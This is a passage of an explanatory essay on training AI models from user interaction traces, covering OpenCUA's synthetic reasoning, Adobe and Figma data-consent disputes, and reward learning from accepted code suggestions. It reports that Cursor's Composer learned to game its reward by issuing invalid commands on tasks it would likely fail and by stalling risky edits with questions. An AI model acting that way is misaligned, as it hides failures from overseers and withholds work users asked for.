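The software then matches each action with an image of the screen from before the pointer began to move. In the frame just before the click, the pointer is already on the right button, which would reveal the answer. This choice is sensible for training an agent, but it discards the pointer's path, and with it any sign that a person hovered over one button before choosing another.

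The resulting dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps, recorded on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Before the final checks, 634 people had contributed, including students, workers from an online platform and the staff of four annotation companies. They chose tasks from a list of about 200 applications and websites, and could use YouTube tutorials for ideas. GPT-4o estimated that only 12.9 percent of the tasks required professional knowledge. The OpenCUA paper acknowledges that annotators may not have known the most efficient way to do a task. An agent trained on AgentNet therefore learns mostly how a reasonably capable person navigates a program.

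The consent procedure is more thorough than the one the Adobe paper describes in a single sentence. Annotators signed a form that covered screen recordings, actions and system information and included an instruction not to record anything private. Nothing left their computers until they uploaded it, and they could look through everything first. A member of the team then reviewed each task, and GPT-4o rated a written account of the task for private content. GPT-4o sometimes wrongly flagged a task because a password field was visible, even though nobody had typed in it. The team rejected tasks that contained private information.

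The team accepts that asking properly for consent skewed the dataset towards people who mind less about being recorded, because those who understood the risks and declined are missing from it. In describing the consent form, the team also doesn't mention a model later writing an inner monologue for the annotators' actions.

### A monologue for somebody else's clicks

The team first trained an agent on recordings that contained screenshots and actions but no reasoning. It completed 4.4 percent of the tasks in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop, with scripts that check whether the computer ends up in the right state. People completed about 72 percent of the tasks.

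Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then wrote the missing reasoning in three roles. As reflector, it compared the screen before and after each step and flagged mistakes and unnecessary steps. The team did not train the agent to copy those steps, but the comments on them showed it how to notice an error and recover. As generator, Claude wrote the thoughts leading up to each action. The goal was the only reason that annotators had supplied, and as summariser, Claude rewrote vague goals more precisely.

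Before writing each explanation, Claude was given the action itself, with a red mark where the person had clicked and an enlarged image of the area. If someone opened the Insert menu out of habit, Claude still had to explain why that was the logical thing to do.

It worked. OpenCUA's researchers ran several comparisons on OSWorld to find out which parts of the method mattered:

| What changed | Tasks completed |
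|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning, without reflection | 11.5% |
| Longer reasoning, with reflection | 15.3% |
| Training on thoughts and actions in one format | 13.1% |
| Training on a mix of three formats | 18.5% |

The first two rows form one pair and the last two form another. The three formats were the action alone, a thought followed by the action, and a description of the screen followed by the thought and the action. The rise from 4.4 to 18.5 percent may have more than one cause, because the final recipe seems to have changed other things too, such as the number of past screenshots the agent sees and the mix of training data.

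The team also varied what the finished agent writes while it works. It completed 18.5 percent of tasks when it wrote a thought before each action, and 16.9 percent when it wrote only a short description of the action. Three runs of a related model differed by about three points, so this gap may be noise. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly during training. That fits a view of it as a teaching aid, which can work well without accurately describing anyone's thinking.

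In 2025, the project's largest model set a record for open models by scoring 45.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Its training data included 8,000 recordings of an AI agent at work as well as recordings of people. In August 2026, the best single model on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had a score of 86.0 percent, and the best system built around a model had 90.2 percent.

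Longer tasks are still harder for AI agents. The median task in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark was released, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. A later model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 41.7 percent of a modified version of the tasks, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev. One common failure in the original test was that agents guessed when they should have asked the user.

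### Useful reasons and true reasons

In both projects, a practitioner may have performed the action, but the annotating model wrote the explanation. This matters less when the action has few possible reasons. If someone told to insert a table clicks "Insert", the reason is fairly clear, and Claude's account of the step is probably close enough. Someone who lowers the contrast of a wedding photograph could have many reasons, so the one GLM-4.5V gave may not be the editor's.

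There is a good case for training on invented reasons. An edit that produced a vintage look is a fair example of how to produce one, whatever the retoucher intended. If the inferred instruction describes the change correctly, a model can learn something true from the pair about the software and about pictures. The filters also remove many of the worst mismatches. OpenCUA's agents improved on OSWorld, and the gain is real because OSWorld's scripts don't score how plausible a monologue sounds.

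But this only defends the usefulness of such training. Good performance doesn't show that a reason is true, because a false one can lead to the same action until the situation changes. A retoucher who softened one couple's wedding pictures to match a family print would leave the next couple's crisp, because there is no print to match. A model that learned "weddings call for a vintage look" would soften those too. Such training teaches a model how to carry out a request, but not when to choose a particular edit or for whom, because nobody recorded the reasons.

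The invented reasons also affect what users are told. Wu and colleagues say their assistant's reasoning is an advantage because it makes the edits explainable, and Lin and colleagues say theirs mimics how professional artists reason. A client could easily mistake such an explanation for a retoucher's expertise, when the assistant learned to produce it from examples written by another model.

Grading agents in more detail can show where they go wrong, but not why a person made a recorded click. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and checks which ones an agent reaches. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent by this method, compared with 83.4 percent on the original benchmark.

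### Asking the person who made the edit

The direct way to check the reasons the annotating model infers is to compare them with the retoucher's own. Before starting on a picture, the retoucher writes down what the client wants and what she plans to do about it. The model then writes its own version from the recording alone, and someone who doesn't know which is which judges whether the two agree. A sample of 400 edits, small compared with the 190,000 training pairs, would measure the rate of agreement to within about five percentage points.

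If the retoucher sees the model's explanation before giving her own, she may well accept it because it sounds sensible. A study that can only ask her afterwards could mix in decoys, which are explanations written for a different edit of the same photograph, and count how often she accepts them. If she approves 80 percent of the real explanations and 70 percent of the decoys, her approval is very weak evidence that an explanation matches her reasons.

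OpenCUA's data would make a first attempt easy, since its annotators did write down their goals. Researchers could hide those goals, have a model infer them from the recordings, and compare the two. Many of the goals are as literal as inserting a table with five rows, so a good result would be better evidence about office tasks than about taste.

Collecting reasons from working professionals is more expensive. XLANG Lab, which also worked on OpenCUA, used interviews and questionnaires to find realistic tasks for *OSWorld 2.0*. Interviews with practitioners produced good material but cost too much to do in large numbers. Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded little, partly because people rarely answered the follow-up questions that would have filled in the missing context. Asking a retoucher a short question at export, while they still remember the job, might work better than either.

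Her answers would also have limits. If Polanyi was right about tacit skill, she can say that the couple wanted the picture to match a print, but may not be able to say why she stopped the contrast slider at −18 rather than −25. This kind of check is therefore much more reliable for goals than for the reasoning behind each step. A better test of the steps is to change the goal by giving her the same photograph without the family print, and see whether she leaves the contrast higher.

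## What designers agreed to at Adobe and Figma

RetouchIQ reports that its training data came from users who had given the required permissions. Most designers give a software company permission less deliberately, by accepting its terms of use and leaving its default settings unchanged. Those terms and settings have caused disputes over AI training at Adobe and at Figma, which makes a program for laying out websites and apps. The disputes were mainly about files, and both companies have published much clearer rules for files than for records of how people work.

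### A switch that was already on

In early January 2023, photographers began complaining about Adobe's opt-out setting for analysing files on its servers. The setting's wording mentioned "techniques such as machine learning", which sounded to many people as if Adobe was building an image generator from their work.

The setting had let users opt out of machine-learning analysis for at least five and a half years before the protest. On a page archived in June 2017, Adobe told users how to untick the box that allowed this analysis. PetaPixel's *Adobe May Be Using Your Photos to Train its AI* (2023) noted that Adobe had last updated its explanation of the setting in August 2022.

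Scott Belsky, then Adobe's chief product officer, replied that the company had never trained generative AI on its customers' content, as Weatherbed reported in The Verge. His reply addressed image generators but not the opt-out default. PetaPixel's *Adobe Says it isn't Using Your Photos to Train AI Image Generators* (2023) identified the opt-out as one of the points of contention, and Windows Central made the same complaint in its headline, *Adobe is saying screw you to creators*.

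Adobe said in a December 2023 version of its FAQ that it pooled users' content and used it "to train our algorithms". This doesn't contradict Belsky's denial, which covered only generative models and not, for example, a program that learns to find the sky in a photograph. But a worried photographer might have assumed the denial was broader.

### The pop-up of June 2024

Adobe changed its terms on 17 February 2024, but most users didn't notice until June, when a pop-up asked them to accept the terms again. Thacker (2024) reported on the graphics site CG Channel that users had to accept before they could keep using the program. The pop-up did not explain how or why Adobe might access their work.

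Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024) reports that some users feared they were giving Adobe unlimited access to everything they made, including work covered by non-disclosure agreements with clients. A designer bound by such an agreement had no authority to accept the terms on the client's behalf, but refusing them meant losing the program, perhaps in the middle of a job. Others complained, in IBTimes India's summary, that Adobe charged people a monthly subscription and then took their content for free.

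Adobe answered that the policy was many years old and that it needed access to deliver online features, such as removing the background from a picture. It also said that it did not view files stored on users' own devices, Digital Trends reported. Tools that run on Adobe's servers do need to receive a picture to work on it. But the word "access" also covers training AI on the picture, which is a different use from processing it for its owner.

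On 18 June, Adobe published revised terms. It had said for some time that it did not train its generative models on customers' work, and the protest led it to put that commitment in the contract. Belsky told PetaPixel that more careful and precise communication could have avoided much of the uproar.

### Adobe's promise about content

Adobe (2025) states in its current General Terms of Use, published that October, that "We will not use your Local or Cloud Content to train generative AI models". Local content is stored on the user's device and cloud content on Adobe's servers. The one exception is work the user submits to Adobe Stock, a marketplace for images, video and other material.

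Adobe trains its Firefly generative models on contributions to Adobe Stock and pays the contributors. Axios' *Adobe's pledge* (2024) describes an annual "contributor bonus". The bonus is for finished work, so a photographer earns nothing extra for a record of how she made it. Adobe lets creators mark a file as unavailable for generative AI training, but it does not accept marked files on Stock, so contributors can't refuse training on a file without giving up the income from selling it there.

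A separate clause allows "content analytics", in which Adobe may examine files on its servers, and how people use its software, to improve products and make recommendations. People with personal accounts, such as freelance designers, have to switch off the analysis of their files themselves if they don't want it, while Adobe automatically opts out business and school accounts, including those of large agencies. The Rhode Island School of Design, which has an enterprise plan, tells its students and staff that the analysis is on by default only for individual paid subscriptions.

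The opt-out doesn't cover programmes that people join to help Adobe improve its software. In the opt-in Photoshop Improvement Program, Adobe may collect the images a user opens, the masks that outline parts of them, and information on how the person uses Photoshop. It trains features such as Object Selection on the images. Participants can't see what Adobe collects before it leaves their computers, and if they quit, Adobe keeps the data it has already collected. Adobe's description of the programme mentions no payment.

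Test versions of Adobe's software always send usage data. Adobe may also analyse the content of people who use these versions, including by using human reviewers, even if they have opted out elsewhere.

### Whether the promise covers clicks

Adobe's promise about generative AI applies to "Content", which its terms define as text, information, communication or material that a user uploads, imports or creates with the software. This clearly includes a photograph and probably includes the slider settings saved inside an uploaded file.

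A log of clicks is harder to classify. The same terms distinguish "how you use our Services and Software" from the characteristics of a user's content, though one could argue that a retoucher creates "information" whenever she moves a slider. Adobe offers separate opt-outs for usage and content. Both switches are on the same account page, where Adobe's assurance about generative AI appears under the one for content, according to Redact's *How to Stop Adobe Analyzing Your Files and Reporting Your App Use*.

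Adobe's other pages don't settle the matter. In its privacy policy, Adobe lists activity logs, documents and photos as examples of content, which would help the retoucher's argument. But in the same policy it describes analysing people's "use and navigation" of its software as something that excludes their content. On a page about its approach to generative AI, Adobe promises more broadly that it does not and will not train generative models on "user data and content" from its applications. A designer could fairly take "user data" to include her clicks, but Adobe says it makes this promise in its terms of use, which mention only content.

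So the contract doesn't clearly protect interaction traces. The broader statement suggests that Adobe keeps them out of generative training, and apart from research such as RetouchIQ, Adobe has not announced otherwise. But that statement is limited to generative models, so it might not cover a model that predicts which tool a designer will want next.

Adobe's rules on usage data have become looser. For older desktop programs such as those in Creative Suite 6, Adobe collected usage data through an opt-in programme, whereas its current terms describe a right to opt out. In 2017, Adobe said that usage data included the menu options and buttons people selected but no information about the content of their files. Adobe now says the data includes page counts, document identifiers and how people interact with their content inside the app.

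### An assistant that remembers

These distinctions matter more now that Adobe sells an assistant that does design work. In April 2026, Adobe (2026) announced Firefly AI Assistant, which takes a request in ordinary words and carries out the steps in Photoshop, Lightroom and other programs. The company said the assistant could learn a creator's "preferred tools, workflows and aesthetic choices", but did not say where that information would go.

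According to Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ*, updated in November 2026, the assistant stores "memories" from its conversations with a user and consults only the few that seem relevant to a request. The user can change or delete them. These memories sound like notes about one person that the model reads when needed, and such notes can personalise an assistant without further training. In June, Adobe described saved preferences as things the user had "chosen to save", but by November the assistant could add memories itself.

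In the FAQ, Adobe repeats that it won't train generative models on "your content", but it doesn't mention the memories. Prompts are more clearly covered, because they count as the user's content under the generative AI terms that took effect in April (Adobe, 2026). The September 2023 terms were much worse for free users, who gave Adobe a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to their text prompts, including design settings such as style (Adobe, 2023). The 2026 terms have no such clause, but its removal doesn't by itself cancel licences already granted.

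Adobe's assistant was still in beta in November 2026, so the beta conditions apply. A designer who wants the assistant to learn how she works has to let Adobe collect her usage data.

According to Adobe's announcement, the assistant will also read reviewers' comments in Frame.io, a review tool, and make the changes they ask for. These comments could supply part of the missing brief. But if comments and prompts count as content and clicks do not, Adobe's promise rules out generative training on the client's wishes but still allows it on the designer's actions. A model trained within those limits would learn what designers do with even less information about their reasons.

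### Figma's training setting

In June 2024, Figma announced AI features and a "content training" setting that controls whether it may train models on a customer's content. The setting was on by default for the Starter and Professional plans and off for the larger Organization and Enterprise plans. Figma explained that its agreements with larger customers are usually more complex and include specific restrictions. As at Adobe, the customers most likely to have a lawyer read the contract did not have to opt out themselves. The setting was also initially off for teams that had already turned off Figma's AI features.

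Figma said it would not begin training until 15 August 2024, which gave customers about seven weeks to decide whether to allow it. Under Figma's published AI terms, an administrator who switched training off after that date protected only new content and edits, and Figma could still train on older work.

Only an administrator can change the setting for a team, according to instructions from DeleteMe, a privacy company. A freelancer can decide for her own account, but the client's administrator decides when she works inside a client's team. If the administrator of a five-person studio never changes the setting, Figma may train on the work of all five. The University of Notre Dame approves Figma for its staff but says they should switch training off on every account, including team accounts.

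The setting also seems not to cover interaction traces. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause on AI from Figma's privacy policy. Under the clause, Figma uses customers' content to improve its services through AI if the setting is on. It also does so with data for which it is the "controller" (the party that decides what personal data to collect and how to handle it), such as usage data. The wording is clumsy, but it most naturally means that Figma may use records of people's activity for AI whatever their administrator chose. Adobe has not published an equally direct statement.

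### *Khan v. Figma*

On 21 November 2025, Raza Khan, a startup founder, sued Figma in a federal court in California. He alleged that the company had trained generative models on files its users uploaded, that it "never asked its customers for permission", and that it had broken earlier promises. He also wanted to represent other subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025). Terms.Law's *Figma and Salesforce Sued Over AI Training Data* (2025) describes the suit as a case about a broken promise, because it concerns customers' files in a product they pay for. Many other lawsuits over AI training concern material copied from the web or from pirated books.

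Figma's public position contradicts at least part of the claim. When it introduced its AI features in 2024, it said that they all ran on other companies' models and that none of those models had been trained on private Figma files or customer data, according to a summary by Best of AI. That denial covers the features available at launch, but not what Figma did after 15 August, when its terms allowed training for any team with the setting on. The setting doesn't fully answer Khan's claim either, because a company can announce a default without asking anyone's permission.

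In May 2026, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that Khan had to take his claims to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides instead of a court. Khan had accepted Figma's terms of service, which let the arbitrator decide even whether the dispute belonged in arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026). The judge therefore did not decide whether Figma had trained on customers' files or had permission to do so. As of early December 2026, the ruling was the latest reported step in the case.

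Figma's terms also bar customers from joining a class action, according to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver*. Even if Khan wins his arbitration, other subscribers will probably have to bring their own claims.

Courts don't always enforce such clauses. In August 2026, another federal judge in California refused to enforce xAI's terms against a user of its chatbot, Grok, because they weren't conspicuous enough on either the sign-up page or the chat screen, PPC Land reported. That ruling decided only where the case would be heard, so it too left the merits undecided.

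### The client who never saw the terms

A designer's file often belongs to a client or shows the client. Adobe makes users responsible for having "all necessary licenses and permissions" for what they upload, and they agree to cover Adobe's costs if somebody brings a claim over it. If a prompt contains someone's personal information, the user must get that person's consent where the law requires it.

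If a retoucher stores wedding photographs on Adobe's servers through a personal account and has never changed the settings, Adobe may analyse them to improve its products. The couple in the photographs have no agreement with Adobe and no setting of their own to turn this off. If they object, Adobe can reply that the retoucher vouched that she had their permission. She could avoid the problem by keeping the files on her own computer, where Adobe does not analyse content for product improvement unless she joins its beta or improvement programmes.

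Adobe's ban on generative training protects the couple because it covers whatever the retoucher uploads. Adobe's summary of the clause refers to "your or your customers' content". Figma's setting doesn't protect a studio's client if the studio leaves it on. That client might have an unreleased product in one of the studio's files but no Figma account. Khan's proposed class would not have included the client either, because it consisted of subscribers.

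### Whether a default is a decision

The companies have a reasonable case for using real files. Adobe says a wide range of images can improve Photoshop's selection tools, and a tool trained only on polished stock pictures may well perform poorly on half-finished work. Both companies publish their settings, and Figma announced its default weeks before it took effect. Asking people to opt in can also skew the sample, as it did for OpenCUA.

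Designers reply that leaving a switch alone is not a decision, and Adobe's history is good evidence for this. The machine-learning checkbox was there in 2017, but the protest came in 2023. The new terms were in force in February 2024, and the outcry began in June, when the pop-up appeared. Both times, people objected once they saw information that was already public, so their earlier silence can't have meant that they agreed. The protesters may not be typical, though, and plenty of others may be happy to help improve the software.

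The number of customers who leave a default on does not show how many agree to it. If 95 percent leave it on, perhaps all of them are content, or perhaps hardly anyone knows the setting exists. A company could find out by asking a random sample of customers, with neither answer selected in advance, and comparing their answers with everyone else's settings. If only 40 percent of the sample said yes, most of the apparent agreement would come from the default.

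In Lightroom's feedback programme, Adobe already asks permission for each image before using it to improve features such as Sky Select. Asking about every click would interrupt designers too often, but a company could ask once per project, when the designer knows whose work it is and can check with the client.

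## Accepted and rejected suggestions in coding tools

When a coding assistant suggests some code, the programmer usually presses Tab to accept it or simply keeps typing. Tool makers collect huge numbers of these responses and train models on them. Unlike a slider setting, each response records the programmer's judgement of a particular suggestion. The programmer makes that judgement within seconds, though their employer may have to run the code for years.

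### GitHub's change of 24 April 2026

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects and sells a coding assistant named Copilot. In March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on "interaction data" from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. Users who had already refused to share this data for product improvement stayed opted out.

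The data GitHub may collect comes close to a full interaction trace:

- suggestions the user accepted or modified
- what the user sent to Copilot, including code the model saw
- the code around the cursor
- comments and documentation the user wrote
- file names, the structure of the repository and how the user moved around in it
- use of features such as chat, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings

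GitHub says it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the files stored on its servers. But Copilot has to process code to help with it, and GitHub treats whatever Copilot processes as interaction data, even if it comes from a private repository. A passage from a private file may therefore become training data once a programmer works on it with Copilot switched on. Over several months, these passages could add up to much of a small project.

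The model may also see code from files the programmer only looked at. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that predict a programmer's next edit, including Copilot's, and found that they send the model recently viewed code and recent edits, including edits the programmer has undone. The paper describes an incident in Cursor in which a developer briefly opened a file containing a secret key, and the editor later suggested the key in plain text. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* says the company uses filters to remove sensitive data.

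Users who don't opt out give GitHub and its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on their inputs and outputs. Opting out stops only future collection. GitHub won't give the data to outside AI companies for their own training, but it may hire service providers to help with its training, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

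To support the change, GitHub said it had trained models on Microsoft employees' interaction data and seen "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". It did not say how large the increases were, which languages they covered, how many employees took part or how much of the accepted code developers kept. GitHub also told users that their data would help Copilot suggest more secure code and catch bugs, but increased acceptance was the only improvement it named. It planned to add data from its own employees, and Meta has also used data from its employees.

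### Why finished code was not enough

The retouching system ATune learned from finished photographs, without any record of how people had edited them. GitHub tried something similar with code, but it didn't work.

GitHub wanted a model that could predict a programmer's next edit. According to GitHub, it first trained a model on its internal pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review before they are added to a project. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code, often did nothing, and performed worse than a language model without the extra training.

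A pull request shows the finished change but not the order of the edits, the attempts a programmer abandoned or the many moments when a tool should suggest nothing. GitHub therefore recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and a model trained on those sessions did better than ordinary models. A small set of good recordings also worked better than a larger, less carefully chosen set.

This is better evidence for the value of traces than anything in the retouching research. But the model's job is to predict what a programmer does next, so it is unsurprising that records of programmers' actions helped. The result doesn't show whether the finished programs were any better.

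### How a press of Tab becomes a reward

Cursor has published more detail than GitHub about training on whether users accept suggestions. Its Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues train it with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model's suggestions vary somewhat at random.

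The calculation requires responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor can't use old logs. It has to release each new version to users and watch what they do with it, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. The model could therefore change several times a day, partly because of how programmers reacted to it.

The model also has to learn when to say nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns +1, a rejected one costs 1 and silence earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

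$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 0.5. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.2, so the model should not make it. Under Cursor's simplified rewards of 0.75 and −0.25, the same suggestion has an expected reward of +0.15, so the model should make it. In general, if an acceptance adds $a$ to the reward and a rejection subtracts $b$, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$.

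The company that sets the rewards also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), from the code-editor company JetBrains, counts a cancellation only when the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, not when they ignore the suggestion and keep typing.

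Whether an ignored suggestion counts as a rejection can determine whether the average reward is positive or negative. Suppose a programmer accepts 30 of 100 suggestions, cancels 20 and ignores 50, with a reward of +1 for each acceptance and −1 for each rejection. The average is −0.40 if ignoring a suggestion counts as rejecting it, and +0.10 if it scores 0.

Cursor's new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. GitHub has published similar figures for three releases of its next-edit model. Multiplying the two changes gives a rough idea of how many more suggestions programmers actually accepted, assuming that both companies measure acceptance as a share of the suggestions shown:

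| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, acceptance rates rose by about a quarter while the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The models had mostly learned to hold back suggestions that people didn't want. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, and users had complained to GitHub about too many suggestions. GitHub reported a higher acceptance rate from the Microsoft data, but a higher rate doesn't by itself mean that a model writes better code.

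### Training an agent on users' reactions

In March 2026, Cursor described a successor to this method for Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it.

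The rewards depend on more than whether the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the project rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. These gains are small, but keeping an edit is a better sign that the programmer could use the code than accepting it.

Composer also learned behaviors that increased its reward without improving its work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward.

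GitHub built the original Copilot to get the highest acceptance rate possible. Its *The road to better completions* concedes that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company began to count the characters that users accepted and kept as well. An early version of its reinforcement learning then caused the opposite problem, producing long suggestions full of unnecessary comments. Besides measuring acceptance, GitHub now runs automated tests on suggested code and has a language model judge its quality.

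Jackson and colleagues argue that users are hard to fool because they are trying to get things done, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That may be true for problems a user notices quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security hole that somebody discovers months later doesn't affect the reward.

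### What happens after Tab

Accepting a suggestion may not mean that the programmer wants the code. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, studied an assistant for Ansible, a language for automating the set-up of computer systems. People who used the assistant on more than one day received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 65.9 percent of them. They later deleted 18.2 percent of the suggestions they had accepted and rewrote at least half of the code in each of another 6.6 percent.

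The researchers proposed a stricter measure that excludes these suggestions and any in which the user replaced the central command. The acceptance rate by that measure was 49.1 percent, so about a quarter of the acceptances would have been misleading as training data. The researchers could not tell why people deleted so much, but one of their guesses is that grey preview text is hard to read, so people accept a suggestion to read it properly.

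That assistant was small and its data ends in May 2024, but newer data shows a similar pattern. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed accepted suggestions from 20 models through later edits by 1,141 developers. The developers abandoned 31 percent of the suggestions within 15 minutes. They tended to keep a suggestion almost whole or remove it completely, and this varied little between models.

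Waiting 15 minutes before counting an acceptance would therefore catch many of the mistakes, but it wouldn't remove differences between people. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers with higher past acceptance rates. Some of those developers may get better suggestions, but others probably press Tab more readily. If a company counts every acceptance equally, most of the positive examples come from the people who accept suggestions most often.

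Acceptance is still worth using because it reflects something programmers value, the feeling of making progress in their work. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), GitHub's researchers compared several measures with programmers' own reports of their productivity. They were surprised to find that acceptance rate matched those reports better than their measures of how much code persisted. Even a suggestion that a programmer later deletes may have shown her how to start.

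### Security and upkeep

The employer has other things to worry about. Take the earlier rewards of +1 and −1, and a suggestion with a 60 percent chance of acceptance. Its expected reward is +0.2, so the model makes it. Now suppose that one in 20 such suggestions contains a security flaw the programmer won't notice, and that fixing the flaw later costs the employer 30 times what a good suggestion is worth. For the employer, the calculation is

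$$0.6 \times (0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 30) - 0.4 = -0.73$$

The employer would want the model to make no suggestion. The numbers are invented, but no amount of acceptance data would correct the model's choice, because the flawed suggestions receive +1 like the others.

Many programmers don't look for such flaws before accepting a suggestion. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 385 people, 241 of them professional developers, about next-edit suggestions. Although 81.1 percent had noticed security problems in the suggestions, only 12.3 percent said they explicitly checked for them, and 32 percent said they skimmed the code or rarely examined it closely.

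People have more time when they review a whole pull request, but security may still have little influence on their decision. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at AI agents' pull requests that nobody had discussed and found that their effect on security made no difference to whether projects accepted them. However, more than 98 percent caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, so reviewers rarely had such an effect to consider. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a security scanner on 675 pull requests that dealt with security. It found new weaknesses in 11.1 percent of the Cursor pull requests that projects accepted and 20 percent of those they rejected. That suggests some filtering, but each percentage represents only about three pull requests with new weaknesses.

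AI-written code is not necessarily worse than human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) counted 10.04 automated warnings per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of comparable human code. The two were about equal for the most serious security warnings, and the AI code did worse in the language C. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) looked at open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor. In a sample of warnings, new ones about overly complex code rose from 7.6 to 22.9 per project per month. Projects also produced code faster after adopting Cursor, which may account for part of the rise.

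The evidence on upkeep is just as mixed. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and found that people did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. In November, the same researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) to test how far such findings depend on the method. Code from agents that work under close human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, whether its code outlasted human code depended on the statistics used. An earlier study by Xia and Miller had found that agents' code needed more bug fixes, but when Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, that result depended on how they separated bug fixes from other changes.

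Lines of code may go unchanged because they are good or because nobody dares to change them. Survival is still closer than acceptance to what an employer pays for. A tool maker could reward a model for suggesting code that survives, but it would have to wait months to find out which code did. Cursor's method needs a response within hours, while the model that made the suggestion is still in use.

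### What programmers get in return

JetBrains has offered some customers something in return for their data. In *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (September 2025), the company asked users to share their edit history, their use of the terminal (a window for typed commands) and their exchanges with AI features, including pieces of code. It had already trained models on such data from its own staff and called the results promising, but gave no figures.

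Selected companies that agree to share data can get a free year of all JetBrains' tools for their employees, according to JetBrains' *Get a Free One-Year All Products Pack for Your Organization*. An administrator must approve the sharing for the whole company, but employees can switch it off in their own editors. The employer saves the cost of the licences, and the programmers whose work JetBrains records get tools their employer would normally have bought for them.

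People with free JetBrains licences for study, hobbies or open-source work share their data by default, and can opt out. Paying individuals share nothing unless they opt in, and JetBrains doesn't offer them anything for doing so. The company keeps the data for one year, according to its *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice*. After users complained, it postponed the collection to a later version, made opting out easier and said it was working towards separate controls for each project.

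Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira and the shared-document system Confluence, announced a broader change for 17 August 2026. Its *Data practices built for responsible AI* distinguishes "in-app data", such as the text of pages and tasks, from "metadata". Metadata includes common phrases from searches and AI chats, as well as measures such as a page's complexity. Atlassian removes names and combines data from many customers before using either kind to improve its products for everyone.

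| Product and data | On by default | Off by default or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, interaction data | Free, Pro, Pro+ | Business, Enterprise |
| JetBrains editors, detailed code data | Free non-commercial licences | Paying individuals, all companies |
| Atlassian, in-app data | Free, Standard | Premium, Enterprise |
| Atlassian, metadata | All plans | Some government, health and financial customers |

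Only Enterprise customers can switch off metadata collection. According to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*, a company that moves from Enterprise to a cheaper plan loses that choice, and Atlassian turns collection on after 30 days' notice. In-app data is easier to withdraw. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* reports that Atlassian promises to delete this data within 30 days of an opt-out and retrain any affected models within 90. GitHub's opt-out is weaker because it stops only future collection.

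Atlassian's data could also supply information that records of coding lack, because a Jira task often includes what somebody asked for and why, and the comments show whether they were satisfied. A model trained on both the task and the code would have at least part of the brief. Atlassian describes more modest uses, such as better search results and suggestions for the next step in a task.

### Why organisations are exempt

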